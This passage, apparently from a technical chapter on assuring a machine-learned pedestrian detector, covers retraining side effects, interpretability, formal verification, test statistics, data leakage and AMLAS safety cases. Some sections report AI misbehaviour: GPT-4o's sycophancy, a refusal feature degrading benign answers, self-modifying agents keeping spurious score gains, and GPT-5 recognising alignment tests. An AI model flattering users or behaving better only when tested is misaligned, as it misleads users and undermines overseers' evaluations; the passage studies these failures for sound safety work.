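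A single update shows how a repair can cause damage elsewhere. If the developers update the detector on image x with learning rate η, the score of another image z changes by approximately

−η ∇ℓ(x) · ∇f(z),

where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, ∇f(z) is the gradient of the score of z, and the dot means that corresponding entries are multiplied and the products added. The score of z stays put only if this sum is close to zero.

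For example, a detector might have two parameters and a detection threshold of 0.5. Image x shows a pedestrian away from a crossing, who scores 0.4 and is missed. The gradient of the loss on x is (−2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.2 to the first parameter and subtracts 0.1 from the second, which raises the score of x to about 0.6, so the detector now finds this pedestrian. Image z shows a wheelchair user who scored 0.6 before the update, and the gradient of that score is (−0.5, 1). The same update changes the score by −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2, to 0.4, so the detector now misses the wheelchair user.

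Over a whole training run, the result might look like this, again with illustrative figures.

| Encounters | Number | Misses before the repair | Misses after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians away from a crossing | 200 | 40 | 6 |
| Wheelchair users | 100 | 2 | 14 |
| All others | 9,700 | 38 | 36 |
| Total | 10,000 | 80 | 56 |

The repair reduced the total number of misses by 30% but raised the miss rate for wheelchair users from 2% to 14%. The team will discover this increase only if it counts misses among wheelchair users separately.

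Even if a repair makes nothing else worse, the team has to show that it removed the cause and not just one symptom. Delseny and colleagues expect an investigation after a catastrophic failure to identify the root cause and produce evidence that the fix works. They add that an explanation would be especially valuable if it established the scope of the failure, which is hard to determine because the failure arises inside the model. For example, if the car hit someone who stepped out between parked cars, the developers might add 500 images of people between parked cars, retrain, and see the misses there disappear. If the real problem was the absence of stripes, people at bus stops would still be in danger. The evidence for a repair should therefore include new encounters of the kind that failed, encounters that differ from them in one respect at a time, and encounters that the old detector handled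 correctly.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The most direct remedy is a model that people can read. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input, so the path through those questions explains the answer. Delseny and colleagues point out that such a tree fully describes the decision process, and that programmers can write detailed software requirements from it. A reviewer can search the tree for a branch that depends on stripes.

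Reading one path is much easier than reading the whole tree, though. A path of 20 yes-or-no questions is short, but a full tree of that depth has about a million endpoints. The questions also have to be meaningful. A reviewer can read "Is pixel 48,210 darker than 90?" but learns nothing from it about pedestrians. Delseny and colleagues list neural networks as the technique that works well on inputs with many dimensions, such as images, and describe decision trees as unstable. A readable model is therefore a good choice when its inputs are a few meaningful measurements, such as speed and distance. It could determine when to brake, but probably not whether a camera image contains a person.

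The detector's developers could keep the network and use a separate method to explain its outputs, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the score. In 2021 Delseny and colleagues found that methods for producing accurate explanations were not fully reliable, or not even feasible, and that concrete ways to show that an explanation is correct were lacking. In 2026 Staeves and colleagues noted that most explanation methods need valid input data, which investigators may not have, and that the results are hard to defend in court because nobody has quantified their uncertainty.

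An explanation can still suggest what to test. If the highlighted area covers a pedestrian's legs and the stripes beneath them, the developers have a reason to run a paired test with the stripes removed. The score from that test belongs in the safety file, whereas the highlighted picture shows only why they ran it.

### Looking for mechanisms inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal computations that produce a behaviour. They can then change one of those computations and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

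Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer. They traced the drop to features, which are patterns of internal activity that they associate with a concept. Features for detecting harm interacted with one for refusal, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

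This is stronger evidence than a highlighted picture, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause. The case is also favourable, since they chose the behaviour partly because it is easy to trigger and measure. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like preliminary work shown at a lab meeting. About nine questions still came out wrong. The researchers found a cause inside the finished model, but not what in training produced it. Anyone using the suppression as a repair would have to find out what else it changes, since a feature linked to refusal may well matter for other requests.

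Tools for reading a model's internal state are improving. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a language model represents in its middle layers. The original averaged its measurements over many positions in the text, some of them very noisy. The new version sorts internal activity into clusters, largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's evaluations, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. The need for so much filtering shows that a plausible word in the readout may be noise.

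Interpretability researchers now have more modest goals. During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what Smith calls pragmatic interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers taking this approach try to solve specific problems directly and measure their progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully to spending more time on the causes of particular unwanted behaviours, including cyberattacks that AI systems directed at real people and systems. Lindsey also reports that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. This work may help an analyst with a specific failure, but a safety argument should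 not depend on a complete account of a network.

### Proofs about a finished network

In formal verification, a program called a verifier proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range, without anyone needing to understand why. For example, if a score is 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2, simple arithmetic shows that the score must lie between 0.6 and 0.9 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. Networks are harder to verify because many of their units output zero up to some threshold and increase beyond it, so each of these units can double the number of cases. Verifiers calculate rough limits for many cases at once and split them up only where the limits are too loose.

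*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) requires a formal method to be sound, meaning that any property the tool establishes must be true of the program as it actually runs. A sound tool may still fail to prove a true property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the tools' progress. A check can prove a property, refute it with a counterexample, or end without an answer. The table gives the overall winner's results.

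| Task | Checks | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photograph classifiers, mostly checks chosen to be hard | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

When researchers first ran the ACAS Xu checks, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The networks have only 300 units and five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write down useful properties, such as that the system does not advise unnecessary turns.

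Verifiers for images usually check robustness to small changes in every pixel, because no one can describe "a person in dark clothing" as a range of pixel values. One CIFAR-10 network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66.0% of them against changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. Swapping a light coat for a dark one might change a pixel by 160 levels. Verification can also take too long. Across six such classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 checks had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

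Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Some errors could go unnoticed, because the organizers can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 checks, one tool reported 200 proofs and the winner reported 123. The designers of that set had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. Rounding is another possible source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that others can check.

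Delseny and colleagues suggest that a formal proof of the top-level requirements could justify lighter demands on the training steps, because the proof would hold however the network was produced. This is plausible for a system like ACAS Xu. For the pedestrian detector, the team can at most prove that small changes in brightness do not hide particular pedestrians in particular images. The team also has to repeat every check after each retraining, since a proof applies to one set of parameters. Urban and Miné describe training and data preparation as critical but often neglected, and most of the methods they reviewed verify networks that are already trained.

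## What validation can and cannot show

Formal proofs cover only narrow properties of the pedestrian detector, so its developers have to test most of its behaviour on examples. Testing is the main check on training, but it can also fail, most seriously by passing a dangerous detector, so it needs its own row in the FMEA.

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) repeats an engineering saying that "tests reveal the presence of problems, but not their absence". A test with no failures can still put an upper limit on how frequent problems are, and that limit depends on the size of the test.

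### The size of a failure-free test

Suppose the detector misses a share p of the pedestrians it meets. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the team wants confidence C that the true miss rate is below p, a detector with a miss rate of p should have a chance of at most 1 − C of passing. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

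| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters without a miss, at 95% confidence | Misses per day at that rate, if 100,000 cars each have one encounter a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 0.1 |

For small p, the required number is about 3/p. If 100 test cars each met 20 pedestrians a day, they would need about four years to collect 3 million encounters. The count would start again after every retraining.

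The 95% is not the probability that the detector is safe. It means that a detector at the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. Even this holds only under four assumptions:

- The encounters are a random sample of those that customers will have.
- The outcome of one encounter reveals nothing about the outcome of another.
- The developers fixed the detector and its threshold before the test and never used these encounters for development.
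- The testers label and score every encounter correctly.

The second assumption often fails because test encounters come in groups. A detector that struggles with low sun may miss several people on the same evening drive. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, therefore calculated the uncertainty of their driving results by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes. If each drive supplies m encounters whose outcomes have correlation ρ, a standard approximation from survey statistics is that n encounters provide only as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 encounters per drive and a correlation of 0.1, the team needs about 3,260 encounters instead of 299.

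Cross-validation has a similar problem, because its repeated tests share training data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) calculated 95% confidence intervals from cross-validation in the usual way on more than 1,800 datasets. Only about 55% of the intervals contained the score measured on a large separate set.

A failure-free test also rejects many good detectors. A detector that truly misses 1 pedestrian in 200, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. A larger test can allow some misses at the same confidence, for example 1 miss in 473 encounters or 83 misses in 10,000. The detector that misses 1 in 200 would almost always pass the 10,000-encounter test.

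The earlier detector had 80 misses in 10,000 validation encounters and would appear to pass this larger test too, but its developers had used those encounters to choose it from twenty candidates.

### The best of twenty

Suppose all twenty candidates truly miss 1.2% of pedestrians, so none meets the limit. On 10,000 encounters, each should miss about 120, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.012 × 0.988), or about 11. The lowest of twenty independent results is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The best-scoring candidate should therefore show about 100 misses, or 1.0%, and appear to meet the limit.

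A single candidate with this miss rate would show 100 misses or fewer only about 3% of the time. With twenty such candidates, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, even if no one cheats or makes a mistake.

The calculation treats the candidates' errors as independent, but real candidates do badly on many of the same encounters. If their scores have correlation ρ, the expected advantage of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

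| Correlation between the candidates' scores | Expected miss rate of the best of twenty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% |
| 0.4 | 1.04% |
| 0.9 | 1.14% |

The two detectors in the churn example, which shared 40 of their 100 misses, have a correlation of about 0.4. Correlation reduces only the luck that comes from choosing the best candidate. If the 10,000 encounters happen to be easy, all twenty candidates will still look better than they are.

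Selecting the best candidate distorts results much more on small groups. If each of twenty detectors truly misses 10% of people in dark clothing at night, the lowest miss rate among them on 200 such encounters should be about 6%, again assuming independent errors. A team that picks the detector with the best night-time result should expect it to do worse on new night-time encounters.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage is genuine. Roth's experiments on 2,047 datasets partly separate this genuine advantage from luck. They use tabular data rather than images, and they measure AUC, as the pneumonia study did. The table shows how much the AUC rose when Roth picked the best of several models by their test scores.

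| Examples in the dataset | Best of several model configurations | Best of ten random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 500 | +0.049 | +0.060 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

Choosing among seeds brought almost no gain on large datasets, which suggests that the gain on small ones was mostly luck. The gain from choosing among configurations persisted, and Roth attributes what remained to real differences between the models. The last row comes from a smaller group of datasets, so the trend down each column is only approximate.

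### Leakage from the test into training

Leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use reaches the model during development. The simplest case is a test image that is also in the training set. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) describes subtler ones. Brain scans of twins resemble each other, so a model trained on one twin and tested on the other scores better than it would on a stranger. One study reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans, but its journal retracted it because the researchers had chosen the model's inputs in a way that leaked information.

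Such errors are common. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers in 17 scientific fields whose results leakage had invalidated, and by mid-2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Roth. Leakage can also occur in a public dataset that many teams use. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) reports that 93.45% of the 60,317 validation images in one collection of aerial photographs were also in its training set. Some models trained on this collection reproduced mistakes in the training labels, which is strong evidence that they had memorized the images.

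*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a review of medical studies, found higher reported accuracy in studies with more severe leakage. Other differences between the studies may have contributed.

Some kinds of leakage inflate test scores much more than others. Developers often rescale their data before training, and textbooks warn against using the test data to compute the scale. In Roth's experiments, this mistake had almost no effect, but copies of test examples in the training data inflated scores considerably, especially for models that can memorize individual examples. It is unclear whether the same ranking holds for images, but an analyst with limited time has good reason to look for copies first.

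*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes two typical ways that driving data leak between training and test sets. Nearly identical images from one sequence can end up in both sets, or both sets can come from the same parts of a city. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the second problem in models that map the road from camera images. All of the models did much worse when the training and test sets came from separate places.

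Poh and colleagues have since found the same effect in models that plan a car's path. In NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for such models, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers split the data again, which reduced this share to 0.2%. They trained each model once on each split and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training.

| Model | Score, original division | Score, separate places | Complete failures, original division | Complete failures, separate places |
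|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP, which has no cameras or other sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

DrivoR failed completely about twice as often, although its score fell only from 93.2 to 89.7. The drop was also concentrated where the original training drives had passed. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points in those places and 0.7 elsewhere, so the model had apparently memorized locations rather than learned to drive better.

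By contrast, an earlier study by Löwens and colleagues found that removing Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data caused no drop on a test that partly uses computer-generated views. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in other cities. The two studies used different models and kinds of scenes, so the disagreement is not fully resolved. A carmaker that tests on recorded drives should still keep the training and test locations separate.

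*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a check for duplicate images that uses perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar images. Comparing these codes can detect consecutive frames of one video but may miss two views of the same crossing from different directions, so the developers also need to compare locations and recording dates.

### A test set that does not represent the road

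A test set with no leakage can still contain the wrong mixture of encounters. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 in 1,000 encounters, and a detector misses all of them but nobody else. If passing a test requires no misses in 299 random encounters, the detector has a 74% chance of passing, because the test will usually include no wheelchair users. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 wheelchair users, the team needs 299 encounters with wheelchair users. Collecting that many through random driving would take about 299,000 encounters, so the testers have to seek them out.

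A test set with extra rare cases does not directly give the overall miss rate. The team can calculate it by multiplying the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of real encounters and adding the results. This requires estimating the shares, and the estimates can be wrong or go out of date.

Kroll and Berzins describe the same difficulty for a system that looks for periscopes at sea. Nearly all available images show empty ocean, and although engineers can simulate scenes with periscopes, they cannot ensure that these resemble a future conflict. They also discuss software that warns hospitals of sepsis. Early results were promising, but some of these tools later became less useful in the same hospital or worked poorly in others.

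Kroll and Berzins recommend measuring errors separately for each group that matters, and point out that identifying those groups requires knowledge of the application. According to the National Academies, testers can measure how well a system detects the unfamiliar objects they have collected, but they cannot check before deployment whether those objects resemble the unanticipated ones it will encounter.

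### Using the same test set again

Developers often score successive versions on the same test set. If version 7 scores worse than version 6 and they undo the change, they have used the test set to make a design choice. Sasse and colleagues therefore call for new, unseen data to check every choice that depends on data.

Older evidence suggested that breaking this rule did little harm. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but models that had done better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones too. Roth takes the drops as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the scores. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, attribute them mainly to differences between the old and new images, and *What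 Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) supports this reading. This explanation also fits the stable rankings better, since models tuned closely to the old images should have lost their lead on the new ones. The cause hardly matters for a safety argument, because the old scores overstated accuracy on new images in either case.

Fregonara and colleagues also measured the effect of reusing the test set directly. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks and chose the best of 30 settings, once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.81 points on a small language task. The best model remained the best on all five tasks when they tuned every model on the test set.

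Fregonara and colleagues conclude that such results can still be useful for comparing models. An error of 0.2 percentage points rarely changes which detector ranks best, but it is enough to make a miss rate of 1.2% look like 1.0%, which matters when the rate must meet a safety limit. Fregonara and colleagues also used random search, in which one result does not influence the next setting. A developer who studies each result before choosing the next change could adapt more closely to the test set.

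One explanation for the reassuring evidence is that developers mostly react to clear new records. Blum and Hardt turned this into a method called the Ladder, in which a leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the record by a large enough margin. The number of test examples needed to keep the leaderboard accurate then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria, because a model can then set a record in many ways. With enough criteria, the required number of examples can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. If submissions increase from 100 to 10,000, the logarithm of that number doubles, but its square root grows tenfold.

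They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. When they received feedback on several criteria, their model ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when they received only an overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

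For the braking system, separate miss counts for night, rain and wheelchair users are the best protection against detector B, but they also give the developers more results to adapt to. The team can use these counts freely on the validation set and keep the final test's counts hidden until the one time that test is used.

Automated development makes the problem more pressing, because a program can try many more changes than a person can. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studied AI agents that modify themselves and keep changes that appear to improve a benchmark score. Even with 10,000 test items, one existing method accepted 71 changes that were not real improvements. Selective reporting has a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and found that privately testing ten variants of a model raised the best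 score by about 100 points.

### When the metric misses the hazard

A large, fresh and representative test can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the testers count an encounter as a success if the detector reports the pedestrian at any time. Of 10,000 pedestrians, it never reports 80 and reports another 150 too late for the brakes to help. The measured miss rate is 0.8%, but the rate that matters for H1 is 2.3%. Testing more encounters would make the measured rate more precise without correcting this error.

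The choice of metric can also change which model wins. Roth found that it reversed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets.

A 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how several checks can miss the same problem. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT used. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company had changed and how it had tested the new version.

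OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

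Selection also played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many versions, kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested these on some users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

| Check before release | Result | Why it missed the problem |
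|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | HH was among the best versions | They focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the update | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy was not on their list, and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |

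The user trial was a weak check because it measured nearly the same thing that training had rewarded. People who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up in training and prefer it in a trial. Ten times as many users would probably have given the same result with more confidence. The expert testers had the best evidence because they were not limited to measuring user approval.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, two days after the release, and began reverting fully to an earlier version on Monday. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that this version, from March, was also among those OpenAI's chief executive had called too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

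OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on offline tests fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. Because OpenAI had used a similar score as a reward in training, the offline result is not fully independent evidence. The measurements from real conversations are more convincing, though they still depend on a scorer that can recognize subtle flattery.

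### Models that recognize a test

Language models raise a further problem, because they may notice that they are being tested and behave differently. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed in 14% of samples that it was aware of being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaves better in these tests than in ordinary use. Within individual test environments, however, Apollo found no consistent link between awareness and deception.

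Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognizes them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 14% of the tests, the measured rate will be 4.3%, close to the true rate, but if it recognizes 90%, the measured rate will be only 0.5%. Testers do not know what share of tests a model recognizes, since it may recognize a test without writing that it has. Making tests resemble ordinary use helps, and so does comparing their results with samples of real conversations.

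### An independent final test

The National Academies recommend that the people who verify and validate a system work separately from those who specify and build it. The separate team should write its own data requirements, and a separate data management team should collect the data. For the braking system, the final test could run as follows:

1. **Set the rules.** Before anyone sees a result, the test team writes down the conditions to test, how it will count a miss, the limit for each condition, the confidence level and the number of misses it will allow. H2 needs its own limit. If the limit is one needless braking in 1,000 hours, the car must drive about 3,000 hours without one to meet it at 95% confidence.
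2. **Collect new encounters.** The team records them in places and on drives that supplied no training or validation data. It checks for copies, and counts drives as well as encounters.
3. **Freeze the detector.** The developers hand over the exact parameters and threshold that will go into the car, after any compression. The test team records a digital fingerprint of the files so that nobody can change them unnoticed.
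4. **Test the test.** The team first runs a detector with a known defect, such as detector B. If that detector passes, the test is too small or measures the wrong thing, and the team has to correct it before continuing.
5. **Run it once.** The team scores every encounter. If an image is unusable, someone who does not know the detector's output decides whether to exclude it.
6. **Apply the rules.** The detector has to pass in every condition. A good result in daylight cannot make up for a bad one at night.
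7. **Retire the data after a failure.** The developers may study the misses and use the images for training, but the next version needs a new test set.

Retesting also increases the chance that an unsafe version passes. If the team tests five unsafe versions in turn, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The team can compensate by planning for five attempts and allowing an unsafe version only a 1% chance of passing each one. For a failure limit of 1 in 100, a version must then complete 459 encounters without a failure, instead of 299, and each attempt needs a new set of encounters.

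Separate teams can still overlook the same conditions. If neither team thinks of wheelchair users, the detector can pass without being tested on them. The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently, and treat good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. The disagreements may be more useful, because if only one team lists a condition, the others might have left it out of the test.

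## Choosing safeguards and judging the remaining risk

A detector can pass an independent final test and still be too dangerous for the road if its requirements were too loose or the rest of the car cannot compensate for its remaining misses. The analyst therefore has to turn findings about training into requirements, help choose safeguards that meet them, and set out the reasoning so that an assessor can challenge it. Safety engineers call the result a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

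AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages: scope, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through them for a stop-sign detector.

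### From a finding to a requirement

Developers who follow AMLAS write each requirement in two forms. They first state what the component must do, whatever technology they use. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The developers then translate this into a requirement they can measure on a model's output. For instance, the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person.

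For the braking system, the first form of the requirement for H1 is that the detector reports a pedestrian early enough for the brakes to help. To measure this, the developers need a distance. If the car travels at speed v, the brakes take a time t to act and the car then slows at a rate a, it stops after

d = vt + v²/(2a).

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. A first report at 15 metres is therefore a miss at 50 km/h but a success at 30 km/h, so the testers have to record speed and distance for every encounter.

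The analysis of training adds requirements of its own. The limits here are illustrative.

| Finding | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Training can produce a detector that is weak at night | Miss at most 10% of people in dark clothing at night, counted separately |
| The detector may rely on crossing stripes | Miss at most 2% of pedestrians away from a crossing |
| The developers may forget needless braking when they design the loss or reward | Cause at most one needless braking in 1,000 hours |
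| A retrained detector can miss people whom the old one found | A named person reviews every new miss before release |

The numerical limits need justification, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for deciding how much risk is acceptable: a comparable existing system, established standards, and the views of people who know the setting well. They also let developers set looser requirements for the model where a component that does not use machine learning backs it up. This is sensible, but it makes the detector's limits depend on the rest of the car. If the carmaker later removes the backup radar, the limit of 1 miss in 100 is no longer justified, even though the detector has not changed.

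### The claims about training

The model-learning stage of AMLAS covers roughly the same steps as the training phase but uses different names for the datasets. Developers hold back the "internal test data" while creating candidate models, then use them to choose among those models, so these data serve as a second validation set. The "verification data", which the developers never see, are the test set.

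The table applies the stage's six claims to the pedestrian detector, and its last column gives examples of what would defeat each claim.

| Claim | Supporting record | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The development of the model is sufficient | The records for the claims below | The failure of any claim below |
| The chosen detector meets its safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results, with a justification that they are enough | The developers tuned on the same encounters, or counted only total misses |
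| The development approach is sufficient | The records for the next three claims | The failure of any of those claims |
| The type of model is appropriate | Model development log | The network is too slow for the car's computer, or nobody compared it with an alternative |
| The model's parameters are appropriate | Model development log | A setting has no recorded reason, or the detector got worse when the developers rounded its parameters |
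| The development process is appropriate | Model development log, including the choice of software tools | The log omits failed runs, or a time limit cut training short |

This approach relies mostly on the development log, in which the developers record and justify each important decision. "We chose 30 passes because it gave the best result" is a poor entry. A better one would compare how many people the model missed after 10 and 30 passes, both in total and among people in dark clothing at night. An assessor can check this entry by repeating the two runs, and see that the developers knew which number mattered.

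The claim about internal test results is only as reliable as the requirements it is based on. Paterson and colleagues recommend keeping every candidate that meets the limits on both missed signs and false detections, then choosing one that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. If detectors A and B produced the same number of false detections, this procedure would distinguish between them only if the requirements included the limit for dark clothing.

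The claim about the type of model often depends on an analogy. In the stop-sign example, the developers choose the object detector YOLO because it has worked in similar applications. They start from parameters trained for an autonomous truck because the driving scenes are alike. Reusing them is a reasonable way to save computing time, but a truck's camera sits higher than a car's, so a child just in front of the bumper looks different in the two images. An assessor should ask for results on the cases where the analogy is weakest.

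The claim that a neural network has "appropriate parameters" is awkward to support. The developers can justify settings such as the learning rate, but for the learned parameters they have to rely on test results.

None of the six claims covers what would happen if the developers retrained the model. Paterson and colleagues note that training is partly random, so every candidate model is different, but they use this variety as a supply of models to choose from. An analyst who has found instability should add a seventh claim, that repeated training with other seeds produces detectors within the limits. The multi-seed test provides evidence for this claim, but a single run that misses 30% of people in dark clothing at night disproves it.

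### AMLAS in use

Paterson and colleagues describe several applications of the method by other teams as well as their own. Borg and colleagues built a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system that uses machine learning and is similar to the one discussed here. They stressed that context and safety requirements are important, especially in combination with simulation, and that the stages need to be repeated. Another team applied the whole method to a wildfire alert system and organized the argument around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

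Festor and colleagues used AMLAS for a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. They had the most difficulty with scope and requirements, before any questions about training came up. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe and how the model could contribute to them.

The applications show that teams outside York can complete a safety case with the method, but they are weaker evidence that the resulting systems are safer. Paterson and colleagues present them as evidence that the method can be applied, and expect their current case studies to provide qualitative insights. One of the open questions they list is how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, and the argument about the braking detector is weakest on that point.

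### Safeguards outside the detector

Some bad detectors will get through training and testing, so the car needs safeguards that work even when the detector is wrong. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to predict the model's wrong outputs, record them in a log and design an acceptable response to each. The failure modes from the FMEA can go into that log.

A supervising function is a small conventional program between the detector and the brakes. It enforces fixed limits, such as a two-second maximum on full braking without a fresh report. Engineers can specify and verify it with established methods because its rules do not come from training. Such limits work best against H2, since the program can shorten or weaken a command that looks wrong. They do much less against H1, because if the detector never reports a pedestrian, the program receives no command to correct.

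Hawkins and colleagues point out that people do not vanish, so a system can fill short gaps in detection by ignoring the disappearance of a known pedestrian for a few frames. They also suggest deciding by the majority of several consecutive frames. As with an ensemble of detectors, voting helps little when the errors occur together. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian because of a dark coat will probably miss them in the next frame too.

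A second sensor channel can supply a report that the detector missed. The benefit depends on how the engineers combine the two:

- **Either channel may brake.** H1 occurs only if both channels miss the pedestrian, but needless brakings add up. Two channels that each cause one in 1,000 hours cause nearly two between them.
- **Both channels must agree.** H2 becomes rarer, but the car now fails to brake whenever either channel misses.

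Engineers can also combine these rules, letting either channel start gentle braking and requiring both for full force.

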